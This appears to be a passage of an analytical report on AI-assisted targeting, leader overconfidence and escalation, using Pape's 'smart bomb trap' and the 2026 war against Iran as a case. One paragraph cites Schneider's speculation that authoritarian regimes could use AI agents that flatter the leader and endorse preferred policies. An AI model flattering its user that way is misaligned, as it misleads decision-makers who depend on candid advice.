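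A direct test of overconfidence would have to measure both users' confidence and their accuracy, because AI could improve accuracy but raise confidence even more. An experiment that counted only wrong answers would make this look like a success for AI. The aircraft studies recorded whether people changed their answers, but not how sure they were afterwards.

### From the analyst's screen to the leader

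A head of government may never see the software's output. Staff decide which options to send up, and AI lets them generate many more. This can raise expectations even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose every option has a true 35 per cent chance of success, and the estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If staff send up only the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 43 per cent when they choose from three options, 50 per cent from ten and 60 per cent from a hundred.

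A longer list of options may also contain a better plan, but staff would still have to account for how many options they considered. If the software tends to recommend force, as some models did in simulated crises, the leader may see several kinds of strike and no serious alternative.

Caveats can disappear as staff shorten a report. An analyst might write that the adversary has an 80 per cent chance of conceding if its army stays out of politics and a 10 per cent chance if it does not, and that the army has a 60 per cent chance of staying out. The overall chance of a concession is then

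0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

If a summary leaves out the condition about the army, the leader sees only the 80 per cent estimate. Human staff also leave out conditions, and a careful AI system might do so less often. But when one model summarises the intelligence and another summarises that summary, the officer who briefs the leader may never have seen the condition, and so could not mention it if the leader asked how sure the staff is.

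The way officials frame a question can also hide alternatives. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that the focus on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made the analysts more prone to false positives. Similarly, a leader who asks an AI system only for the best way to make an adversary yield leaves out the possibility that no strike will work.

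Whether anyone objects to a machine's advice depends partly on how the group reacts to it. West Point's Modern War Institute describes an experiment in which some flight crews received automated cues and others used only a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, the crews that had them followed them more often and talked less before acting. A cabinet has more time than a flight crew and more people with reasons to disagree, but an adviser who doubts a forecast may find it harder to speak up if everyone else treats it as a settled technical finding.

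Groups do not always make their members more cautious. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a modelling study of overconfidence and war, suggests that overconfidence may be worse in groups, organisations and states than in individuals. Friedman finds the evidence mixed, since diverse groups sometimes correct their members' errors and like-minded groups make them worse. In Schneider's cyber games, one player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive". The other team members could do this because they had the standing to refuse, whatever they thought of the technology.

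Armed forces often rely on a person in the loop to catch a machine's mistakes. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the person may not question the machine. Kahn and colleagues also note that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, bad decisions can follow even if no operator has automation bias. Experiments on individual officers would not reveal this error, since the officers would be following the rules.

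Rulers who distrust their own officers may be the least protected from overconfidence. Schneider argues that authoritarian leaders could replace such officers with AI agents designed to support the regime, which would probably flatter the leader and endorse policies the leader already preferred. This is speculation, but a weaker version of the problem could occur in a democracy if a president dismissed sceptical advisers and kept using the AI.

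## Escalation after a strike fails to coerce

A leader who bombs an adversary and gets no concession must either accept the result or use more force. More force can seem sensible even to a leader who no longer expects a quick victory, because the first strike may have made the remaining danger harder to see. This happened after the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The bombs badly damaged them, but inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and a much larger war began eight months later.

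### The smart bomb trap

Three days before that war, *The Smart Bomb Trap* (Pape, 2026) described a sequence of failure, fear and escalation. A precise strike hits its target but does not achieve the attacker's aim. Leaders then fear what the adversary may be hiding, and doing nothing begins to feel negligent, so they use more force, which creates new dangers.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What Pape expects to follow | What leads to the next stage |
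|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bombs nuclear sites precisely | The nuclear programme survives in an unknown form | Fear of a hidden weapon |
| 2 | Bombs the leadership and the regime | The strikes succeed, but the state fragments | Spreading retaliation and uncontrolled risks |
| 3 | Takes territory | An open-ended commitment | |

Pape considers the second stage the turning point. A president can still stop after the first stage and live with the uncertainty, but the second may leave nobody with enough authority to restrain militias or guard nuclear material, so the attacker cannot end the danger just by stopping.

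The theory requires leaders to be both confident and afraid, which is possible because the two feelings can concern different targets. Pape notes that presidents can watch bunkers collapse on live video, and argues that visible destruction gives them a feeling of control. A president could reasonably conclude from the video that bombs destroy whatever they hit, and still worry about everything they have not hit. Finding more targets would then seem to be the solution.

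### What happened to the uranium

American aircraft bombed Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, on 22 June 2025. Pape writes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had by then verified 408 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is fairly close to weapons grade. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives a higher figure of 440.9 kg for 13 June, when Israel began bombing. That is 32.3 kg more than in the agency's previous report, so Pape seems to have used the older figure, which is about 7 per cent too low. The newer figure is an estimate based on information from Iran, inspections up to 12 June and the plants' past output.

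Pape also makes the earlier monitoring sound more complete than it was. Iran had barred many kinds of inspection since February 2021, and in June 2022 it decided to remove monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed. Before the bombing, the agency had permanently lost track of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had made. The bombing therefore left a previously well-measured stock of uranium unmeasured, but Iran's ability to enrich more in secret was already uncertain.

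Inspectors last entered Fordow on 10 June. The agency stopped its inspections when Israel attacked, nine days before the American strike, and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. Iran then responded to the bombing with a law on 2 July suspending cooperation, which also kept the inspectors out. The agency could still assess damage to buildings from satellite images, but it could not measure or locate the uranium.

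Much of Iran's more highly enriched uranium may not have been at Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) reported that Iran had moved significant amounts of it to Isfahan, probably putting some in tunnels there. Isfahan is also the declared site of a new enrichment plant, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had planned to visit on the day the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency also warned that the unverified uranium would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes* (2026).

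The strikes did destroy or badly damage all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had added the last 32.3 kg to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in about four weeks, and at that rate the stock would have roughly doubled within a year. A fair assessment of whether the strikes failed would compare the missing uranium with the larger stock that Iran would probably have had without them.

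The bombing of Iran could have made an Iranian weapon less likely and still given a president good reason to worry more about a surprise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the bombing Iran had a 10 per cent chance of building a weapon within a year, and inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of giving warning if it did. The chance of a weapon without warning was then 1 per cent. If the strikes halved the chance of a weapon to 5 per cent but also cut the chance of a warning to 20 per cent, the chance of a weapon without warning rose to 4 per cent.

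The loss of access also made Iran's cooperation more important, though the strike had been meant to make it unnecessary. Brute force can destroy a plant, but accounting for missing uranium requires Iran to say where it is and let inspectors in. In *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Murphy (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding this in November 2026 and accusing Iran of "stonewalling".

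### Why a weaker side widens the war

An adversary can make it hard for an attacker to keep a war limited. Pape (2026), in *Why escalation favours Iran*, explains that horizontal escalation suits a side that would lose a direct contest. That side can put pressure on the attacker's allies, trade and voters instead of fighting the attacker's main forces. Iran did this in 2026 by striking Gulf states that host American forces.

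Suppose an attacker will give up a war once its losses reach 40 units. Direct fighting adds 2 units a month, so it can continue for 20 months. If the weaker side widens the war, higher fuel prices and quarrels with allies add another 6 units a month, and the attacker can continue for only 5 months. A weaker side that can hold out for a year would lose the narrow war but could, without winning a battle, outlast the attacker in the wider one.

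Killing the adversary's leaders may make escalation more likely. Pape argues that a regime that survives such an attack must quickly show that it still functions, and that widening the war is a visible way to do so. An attacker that judges its progress only by the number of leaders killed could therefore mistake a cause of escalation for a step towards surrender.

Widening a war can also backfire by creating enemies. Amiri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *US-Iran conflict enters new phase as Saudi Arabia helps hit proxies*, report that Saudi Arabia publicly joined military action against Iranian-backed groups in July 2026. In the example, if new enemies cut the weaker side's endurance from a year to four months, that side would lose the wider war as well.

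Pape's older examples, North Vietnam's attacks on southern cities in 1968 and Serbia's mass expulsion of Kosovo Albanians in 1999, fit the definition of horizontal escalation less well. Both raised the political stakes, but they took place where the two sides were already fighting. If almost any damaging response away from the main battle counts as horizontal escalation, a forecast of it is unlikely to be wrong.

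### How well the theory holds up

The best evidence for the trap is a forecast that Pape made before the United States bombed Fordow. In *Eight for Eight* (Pape, 2026), he recounts telling students in May 2025 that such a strike would draw the country into bombing Iran's regime within about a year. The forecast was specific, and the bombing of the regime began within eight months.

It is less clear that American leaders attacked because of fear about the missing uranium. Tollefsen, Gates and colleagues (2026) note in *The US may become trapped in its own escalation* that the American government also justified the war by citing Iran's missiles and navy. A few weeks before the war, Iran had seen its largest protests since the 1979 revolution, and American leaders may have attacked partly because they hoped the regime was about to fall. That explanation would be based on overconfidence, whereas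 Pape's is based mainly on fear, and both predict the same bombing.

Tollefsen and colleagues broadly agree that the trap exists but add a political cause. Once a president has demanded "unconditional surrender", opponents can portray any lesser result as a defeat. This could push a president to escalate even if inspectors had found every kilogram of uranium.

Pape claims that all eight of his forecasts about the war came true, but this record is weaker than it looks. In two of them, he predicted that bombing and then a blockade would fail to coerce Iran. Most coercive bombing fails, so a forecaster who always predicts failure will usually be right without any theory of escalation. Two others concerned attacks on oil exports and could easily have come true together. Pape also chose which forecasts to list and gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated they were.

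One of the eight forecasts matches the original text poorly. Pape credits *The Smart Bomb Trap* with forecasting that Iran would take control of the Strait of Hormuz. The essay does not mention the strait. It predicts that the Iranian state will fragment and that "semi-autonomous actors" will harass shipping. Less than three weeks later, Pape wrote that Iran's rapid retaliation signalled "continuity of command". He was right that bombing the leadership would lead to a wider war, but at first this seemed to happen because the state still worked.

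The theory is hard to refute mainly because, as Pape says, it predicts the direction and order of events but not their dates. In December 2025 the strikes on Fordow would have looked like a limited attack that had ended without escalation, but by March 2026 they looked like the first stage of the trap. Pape also connects the American air patrols over Iraq in the 1990s with the invasion of 2003. If a larger war that comes a decade later still counts as escalation, almost no strike can be a counterexample.

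In October 2026 Pape predicted limited American ground operations in Iran and called the two months after the election of 3 November the most dangerous stretch of the war. In *Trump’s Lengthening “Three-Day” Air Plan* (Pape, 2026), he suggested that an intense bombing campaign might start even before the vote. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 7 December that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, but less intensely than early in the war. The two months are not over, so this is only mild evidence against his predictions.

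Some attackers have not escalated after a limited strike. Israel did not follow its 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor with a campaign against Iraq's government. In June 2026 the United States struck Iran's coast after an attack on a commercial ship. *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the two sides then agreed to stop. The pause lasted only until early July, but later that month President Trump ended two weeks of daily bombing instead of expanding it. The Stimson Center thinks the war was a grave mistake but credits Trump for refusing so far to order a ground invasion.

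These cases rule out a version of the theory in which each stage must lead to the next. Pape doesn't quite hold that version. He says a president can walk away after the first stage, and in March he advised Trump to accept a limited loss. The weaker claim that failed strikes make larger ones more likely is plausible but mostly untested. Testing it would require a list of limited strikes chosen without regard to what followed, a fixed period in which to look for escalation, and a comparison with similar disputes in which nobody bombed.

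Critics also dispute Pape's view of what bombing can do. An Air University article on his theory of denial argues that he judges air operations in isolation from related ones, so his conclusions have little practical value. This seems unfair to his work on Bosnia and Kosovo, where he gives ground forces much of the credit, but it partly applies to his escalation trap, which largely leaves out diplomacy and other pressure between strikes. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises a more moderate position, that further strikes on Iran could still limit its options and create bargaining leverage, but would become less useful without a plan to turn military results into political ones. QOSHE's *Escalation Trap* (2026) contrasts Pape with Elli Lieberman, who argues that states can escape such traps through credibility, manoeuvre and restraint.

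### Drones and milder options

New military technology does not always make escalation worse. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran nearly identical wargames in which an adversary shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Groups that lost a drone escalated less than those that lost a crewed aircraft, according to Lin-Greenberg's summary in War on the Rocks.

Leaders have less to avenge when they lose a machine than when they lose a person. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, and The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) argues that this did not lead to a wider war because nobody was on board. One case cannot prove this, but it is consistent with the results of the wargames. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", which gives leaders options that don't risk a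 pilot.

Drones may also make confrontations more common, because leaders are more willing to send them than crewed aircraft. If a country has 10 incidents a year with crewed aircraft and each has a 20 per cent chance of escalating, it should expect 2 escalations a year. If drones raise the number of incidents to 30 but cut the chance of escalation to 5 per cent, it should expect 1.5. With 50 drone incidents it should expect 2.5, which is more than with crewed aircraft even though each incident is less likely to escalate.

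This evidence applies only partly to AI targeting. Lin-Greenberg studied how a country reacts to losing its own drone, but a government whose commanders have died in an air strike has people to avenge, whether or not software chose the target. AI could offer a similar benefit if it helped an attacker disable one radar instead of bombing a whole base, but leaders would have to want the smaller strike.

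### What AI adds to chosen escalation

Escalation is inadvertent when an accident, a false alarm or a misread signal leads to fighting that neither side intended. Escalation is chosen when leaders know roughly what they are doing and decide to use more force. Pape's trap is about chosen escalation, even if the choice feels forced. The difference matters because a second officer who checks a missile warning can catch a false alarm, but cannot stop a president who has accurate information and wants to bomb again.

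AI could make deliberate escalation more common by making further strikes easier. Suppose a president thinks another round of strikes would cut the chance of a secret nuclear weapon by 2 percentage points, and values preventing the weapon at 1,000 units, so the strikes are worth 20. If the burden of preparing and carrying them out is 30, the president holds back. If software already has a list of targets ready and the burden falls to 15, the president goes ahead, without having become any more confident in bombing.

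Cheaper strikes also make existing overconfidence more dangerous. Suppose another round would really cut the chance by only 1 point, which makes it worth 10, but the president overestimates its value. When a round costs 30, the error does no harm because the president still decides against the strike. Once the cost falls to 15, the same error leads to a strike that isn't worth making. An experiment that measured only leaders' confidence would find that AI had no effect, even though AI had led to another round of bombing.

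Visible success can hide this kind of mistake. Pape's argument is about precision weapons, not AI, but it probably also applies to long tallies of destroyed targets. A tally would not have shown where the uranium from Fordow was, and could even have shown steady progress while it became harder to verify whether the attacker had achieved its main aim.

### Speed, signals and surveillance

Faster strikes leave less time to notice that an adversary wants to stop. If a government needs three days to agree on an offer and get it to the attacker, an attacker that plans a new round every week will usually receive the offer before the next one. An attacker that strikes every day will hit the government three more times first, perhaps killing someone whose consent the offer needs. The government's units may also carry out retaliation that leaders ordered before they changed their minds, which the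 attacker could easily take as a refusal. The attacker could avoid this by scheduling pauses, so software that speeds up strikes makes the problem possible but not inevitable.

Accidents are also harder to sort out when commanders act quickly. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz after Iran had launched drones and missiles in the area. Two days later, US Central Command preliminarily attributed the incident to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to ABC News. If commanders had assumed that Iran was responsible and retaliated within minutes, they would have escalated by mistake.

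But better surveillance could reduce the uncertainty behind the trap. An AI system that tracked trucks leaving a nuclear site, or detected new digging near a tunnel, might have shown the attackers where to look for the uranium. Good evidence that a suspected site was harmless could also remove a reason to bomb it.

A search for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 possible sites contain hidden uranium, and that a system flags 90 per cent of the real sites and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag about 52 sites, of which only about 2 contain uranium. Inspectors could check these 52 much more easily than all 1,000. Without inspectors, a frightened leader may see 52 new targets, each with less than a 4 per cent chance of containing uranium. Surveillance is therefore more likely to calm a crisis when someone can visit the sites it identifies.

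### Nuclear-armed adversaries

Escalation is more dangerous when the adversary already has nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that whether AI makes nuclear war more likely depends largely on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state confident that its weapons would survive has little reason to hand dangerous decisions to machines, but one that fears losing them may be tempted to automate its warning systems, allow local commanders to launch, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be especially tempted.

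AI surveillance could find a state's mobile missile launchers and so weaken its confidence that they would survive an attack. If the state has 20 launchers and an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one survives (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance that at least one survives falls to 18 per cent. The attacker might take this as proof that it could coerce the state safely, but by Horowitz's logic the state would have more reason to put its weapons on a hair trigger.

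Horowitz doubts that attackers will reach such odds soon, because launchers can move after a sensor finds them and before a weapon arrives. Submarines are also hard to track. But he notes that perceptions matter more than real capabilities here, so a state might adopt a dangerous launch policy because it overestimates its enemy's AI.

The speed of AI could increase or reduce the risk of nuclear escalation. If AI makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear losing before they can decide carefully, and prepare to launch nuclear weapons at the first warning of an attack. But software that detects a launch sooner would give them more time to check whether the warning is real. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of an American attack was false. Horowitz worries that someone in Petrov's position might trust an AI system too much to question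 its warning.

Horowitz expects these risks to change as militaries gain experience with AI. At first, militaries may trust AI too much and take chances in a crisis because they wrongly believe they have an advantage in surveillance. After accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore a reliable system that has correctly identified a false alarm. Eventually, their trust should match what the technology can do. He acknowledges that there is not enough evidence to test any of this because the use of AI in nuclear systems is too new.

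## The 2026 war against Iran as a test

The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 is the fullest case so far of AI targeting in a campaign meant to change a government's behavior. It raises three separate questions: whether leaders were overconfident, whether coercion failed, and whether AI contributed to either. Coercion can fail even when leaders judge the odds correctly, and leaders can be overconfident for reasons unrelated to AI. There is much more public evidence on the first two questions than on AI's role.

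### What leaders heard before the war

The most detailed account of the decision is The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reprinted New York Times reconstruction that relies on anonymous interviews. On 11 February, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his team told President Trump and a few advisers that victory was almost certain. They said bombing could destroy Iran's ballistic missile programme in a few weeks, that the government would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, and that Iran was unlikely to hit American interests in neighbouring countries. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, expected street protests to resume. The Israelis argued that intense bombing could then help the opposition take power.

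Mossad's director, David Barnea, had already discussed this idea with senior American officials in January, according to Ynet's *Ambitious Mossad plan to spark Iran uprising seems to fall short*. Analysts in Israel's military intelligence doubted it because they thought civilians were unlikely to revolt under sustained attack. Yossi Cohen, a former Mossad director, had earlier concluded that attempts to start an uprising would probably fail.

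American intelligence officers assessed the Israeli plan overnight and judged that the United States could kill the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, but that hopes for an uprising and a new secular government were detached from reality. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, told Trump on 12 February that the regime-change scenarios were "farcical". Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem", and by this account his decision did not depend on it.

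The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of the 18 American intelligence agencies, finished a classified report about a week before the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Intel report warns large-scale war ‘unlikely’ to oust Iran’s regime* says the report considered a narrow campaign against Iran's leaders and a broader one that also hit government institutions. In both cases, the council expected the clerical and military establishment to follow its plans for keeping power after Khamenei's death. The report seems not to have considered sending American ground troops or arming Iran's Kurds.

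The White House did not say whether anyone had briefed Trump on the report. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, was not at the final decision meeting on 26 February. But Trump had already heard much the same judgment from Ratcliffe, so whether the report reached him probably made little difference.

Trump had also heard warnings about the Strait of Hormuz. For years American officials had played wargames about a major attack on Iran, and participants told the New York Times they had repeatedly concluded that Iran would close the strait. Dennis Ross, who worked in the Obama White House, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026) that players had focused on it first "every single time". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised the danger with Trump before the war, but Trump dismissed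 it because he assumed Iran would capitulate first.

| Question | Hopeful forecast | Cautious forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the attackers kill Khamenei? | Yes (Israel) | Yes (US intelligence) | They killed him on 28 February |
| Would the government fall? | Quite possibly, after an uprising (Israel) | Unlikely (US intelligence) | It survived |
| Would Iran close the strait? | It would be too weak (Israel) or capitulate first (Trump) | Yes (US wargames) | Shipping stopped within days |
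| Would Iran hit its neighbours? | Little risk (Israel) | Risk of regional chaos (Vice-President Vance) | It attacked more than a dozen countries |

The cautious forecasts were more accurate, but none directly predicted whether coercion would work. The National Intelligence Council judged that Iran's government would survive, but a surviving government could still give up its missiles or enriched uranium. No public account contains an official's estimate of how likely those concessions were. The closest is a report from Trump's negotiators, Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff, who said that week that they could probably negotiate something but that it would take months.

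### The course of the war

The government's aims shifted. In early March the White House listed four: destroying Iran's missiles and the means to make them, demolishing its navy, ending its ability to arm allied militias, and preventing it from getting a nuclear weapon. In the same week Trump demanded "unconditional surrender" and suggested that he should help choose Iran's next leader. Price and Jalonick (2026) note in *U.S. intel assessment* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, denied that the war was aimed at regime change, while Trump said he wanted it. The difference between these aims matters for any verdict on the war because Iran's leaders would have to agree to surrender but not to the destruction of their navy.

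Iran's clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader on 8 March, according to Price and Jalonick. Li and colleagues tested language models using a timeline that has him in place by 3 March, which may be based on premature reports. Either way, the succession took little more than a week.

Iran closed the strait in a way Washington had not planned for. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had said in June 2025 that closing it would be "economic suicide" for Iran. Most analysts had assumed that Iran would use mines, which would have stopped its own tankers too. Instead Iran relied mainly on drones and shore-based missiles, and its own oil kept moving for weeks. Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that these cheap drones had no AI, as far as anyone could tell.

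The heaviest bombing ended with a ceasefire on 7 April. Trump then blockaded Iranian shipping, and in early May he told Congress that the war had "terminated". Common Dreams reports that American and Iranian forces exchanged fire again less than a week later. On 19 May Trump said he had been an hour away from ordering new strikes, according to Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026). He held off partly because Gulf leaders feared Iran would retaliate against their oil facilities. In early June Israel struck Iran's largest petrochemical complex, Iran fired missiles towards Tel Aviv, and two more rounds followed, according to Axios' *How Israel and Iran nearly pulled Trump back to war* (2026).

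In mid-June, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding meant to end the war. Iran's hard-line leaders thought their enemies were probably using it to buy time and spent the next two months preparing for a bigger fight, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by the Institute for the Study of War (2026). The United States bombed Iran again for two weeks in July.

By early December, talks had stalled. Iran's top security official said on 4 December that the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. ABC News reports that Iran wants an end to sanctions and the blockade, as well as the other terms of the memorandum. Between 4 and 6 December, British maritime monitors logged six incidents involving tankers in the region and classified five as attacks.

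The strait is dangerous but no longer closed. American forces say that in recent months they have guided more than 4,000 commercial ships, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude, out of the Gulf. Before the war, roughly 20 million barrels a day went through the strait, about a fifth of the world's oil, so 2 billion barrels is about 100 days of normal traffic.

### Did coercion fail?

The campaign did best at goals that did not depend on Iran's consent. It killed Khamenei and many commanders and sank much of the navy. Reports differ on how much else it destroyed. Raw Story's *War leader's rosy Iran testimony just got undercut* reports that Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress in May that the war had destroyed 90 per cent of Iran's defence industry, while American intelligence assessments of its recovery were much less favourable. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent says that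 Iran kept a large percentage of its coastal missile systems and used the ceasefire to dig out launchers that bombs may have buried.

By early December, the war had not compelled Iran to meet the main demands made of it. Iran had not surrendered, given up its claim to control the strait or accounted for its uranium. It had agreed to a ceasefire and signed a memorandum, which may count as partial compliance. But Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), by two Stimson Center fellows, judged the deal a draw at best before negotiators had finished it. Iran also coerced the United States to some extent, since fear of Iranian retaliation helped persuade Trump to call off the May strikes.

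The same article argues that the United States won a war of destruction but lost a war of disruption. Iranian attacks pushed American carriers, tankers and stealth fighters back to Israel, Jordan and the Arabian Sea. From there, American forces could still bomb targets across Iran, but they were too far away to protect ships in a strait 21 miles wide, where a drone from the coast can reach a ship in minutes.

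Schmitt (2026), in *Strategic Attack on Iran*, adds that Iran only has to maintain a credible threat to shipping. Heavy damage might not remove that threat. Suppose, for illustration, that a tanker and its cargo are worth $200 million, the voyage earns a profit of $500,000, and each passage carries a 5 per cent risk of losing the ship. If bombing destroys 90 per cent of Iran's launchers and the risk falls to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is still $1 million, twice the profit. The owner keeps the ship in port, so a report of 90 per cent destruction is accurate but misleading about whether ships will use the strait.

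Schmitt concludes that air power was "both essential and insufficient". He argues that killing Khamenei on the first night used up the attackers' greatest leverage before any bargaining began, and signaled to the remaining leaders that the regime's survival was at stake. His argument is supported by events in 2011, when President Obama secretly warned Khamenei that interfering with the strait would bring a severe military response, and Iran backed down. Ross concluded that Iran would not risk its leaders' survival for the strait. Once the United States had killed the supreme leader and called for the government's fall, his successors could no longer gain much safety by holding back.

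Schmitt also thinks that the opening attack moved faster than Iran could respond, but that the United States had no operation ready to exploit the confusion. His reference to five months of uncontested air supremacy somewhat overstates how long air power was tested, since a ceasefire interrupted the bombing after less than six weeks. Cooper reportedly advised ending the July campaign for lack of worthwhile targets, which weakens the possible defense of air power that the attackers stopped too early.

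Arquilla is harsher in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, arguing that strategic air power "even AI-aided, failed yet again", as it had in Korea and Vietnam, and that AI is more useful in drones that support troops, in maintenance and in logistics. The war supports his claim that better targeting was not enough. It does not show that the AI tools worked badly, and a campaign with the same aims and slower targeting would probably have failed too. Schmitt's account fits the evidence better because it separates what the bombing destroyed from what Iran decided.

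Some observers judge the war more favourably. Early in the war David Deptula, the main author of the daily attack plans in 1991, said on the Mitchell Institute's *Aerospace Advantage* that the strikes appeared to follow a coherent strategy. Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026) summarises Lance Gordon's view that the war has indefinitely limited Iran's nuclear, conventional and proxy power, much as the United States contained Iraq after 1991. If Gordon is right, the war achieved something important, but mostly by brute force, so the result would not vindicate anyone who expected Iran to yield.

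The administration claims more than this. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports that Trump wrote on 3 December that the United States was "kicking the hell out of Iran" with the best blockade in naval history. In remarks published by Air University, Hegseth said that American forces disabled Iran's military and control the strait. He also announced more strikes for that night and urged Iran to make a deal, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that its military was disabled. The blockade may still bring concessions. Intelligence assessments estimated that Iran could endure it for a minimum of 90 to 120 days. More than seven months after Trump first imposed it, nobody outside the two governments can say how close Iran is to its limit.

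### Were leaders overconfident?

The best evidence of overconfidence is what Trump reportedly believed before the war. According to the Irish Times, he had "abundant confidence" that it would be quick and decisive. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew things would be all right, Trump answered, "Because it always is." He expected Iran to capitulate before it could close the strait, although his senior military adviser and years of wargames gave him reason to doubt this.

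No one has reported how likely Trump thought it was that the strait would close, so the size of his error is unknown. The attendance at the final meeting gives some indication, because the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have had to deal with an oil crisis, were left out. He would presumably have wanted them there if he had thought a closure was likely. The White House says that it was prepared for anything Iran did and that American forces destroyed more than 40 mine-laying vessels. Destroying those vessels is evidence of preparation for mines, but mines turned out not to be Iran's main weapon.

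Some of the misplaced confidence came from the armed forces. At a Senate hearing in June 2025, Cooper said clearing the strait would be complex but suggested the military could do it in "weeks and months". He spoke about mines and did not mention drones. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who has run simulated wars with Iran, thinks reopening the strait by force would take at least an army division on the Iranian coast.

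Other advisers were better calibrated. At the final meeting Rubio said the United States should not go to war for regime change or an uprising, but could destroy the missile programme. Forecasts about finding and killing leaders were accurate. Most of the errors were about how the survivors would respond, which is what target data help least to predict.

These accounts may overstate officials' doubts, because officials who talk to reporters after a war has gone badly have a motive to emphasise them. The National Intelligence Council's report is less exposed to this problem, because the council finished it before the war and newspapers described it in the second week. Trump's public statements do not settle what his advisers told him either. The Nightly's *All the President's men* reports that Caine told Trump a war could cause significant American casualties, and that days later Trump publicly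 described Caine's advice as far more reassuring.

The Irish Times account shows how a leader can turn confidence in weapons into confidence in the outcome. Caine might warn about a difficult part of the operation, then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap precision-guided bombs. He meant these as separate observations, but Trump appeared to think the bombs more or less made up for the difficulty. Critics fear that AI targeting will lead to the same error, though in this case a remark about bombs was enough to cause it.

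### AI's part in planning and in the decision

The main evidence that AI did more than find targets is one Wall Street Journal report. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes its statement that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Olson places this use during the strikes, while The Soufan Center (2026), citing the same report, places it in the lead-up to them. The timing matters because a simulation run after the bombing began could not have influenced Trump's decision to start it.

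"Battle scenarios" is also a vague term. A staff might use a simulation to estimate how many interceptors it would need against a missile barrage, or to predict whether Iran's leaders would surrender after a month. Only the second would forecast whether coercion would work. There is no public report that Claude predicted an Iranian concession, or that any simulation result reached Trump.

The Irish Times account of what Trump saw and heard includes Netanyahu's presentation, a video about possible new Iranian leaders, Ratcliffe's briefing and Caine's warnings, but no AI output. This is only weak evidence that there was none, since presidents seldom know what software their analysts use. The officers who assessed Israel's plan overnight may well have used AI. If they did, it helped to produce the sceptical forecast, which was right.

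AI may have affected the decision by making the plan possible. Jones, an expert, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of such speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. According to Schmitt, coalition aircraft hit more than 150 targets in Iraq in the first 24 hours in 1991, compared with more than 1,000 in Iran. A president who can order a sudden attack on that scale may find a quick victory easier to imagine, even if no computer has predicted one.

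The strike on Khamenei seems to have depended more on traditional spying. Two former intelligence officers write in Just Security's *How Good is Our Intelligence on Iran?* that it reportedly began with a human source who knew his routine, and that Mossad hacked Tehran's traffic cameras. They contrast this superb targeting intelligence with poor knowledge of what Iran's leaders intended. Some of their examples are doubtful, because the closure of the strait was predictable without a spy in Tehran. But AI could easily widen the gap they describe, because it improves an intelligence service's ability to find people much faster than its ability to predict what their successors will decide.

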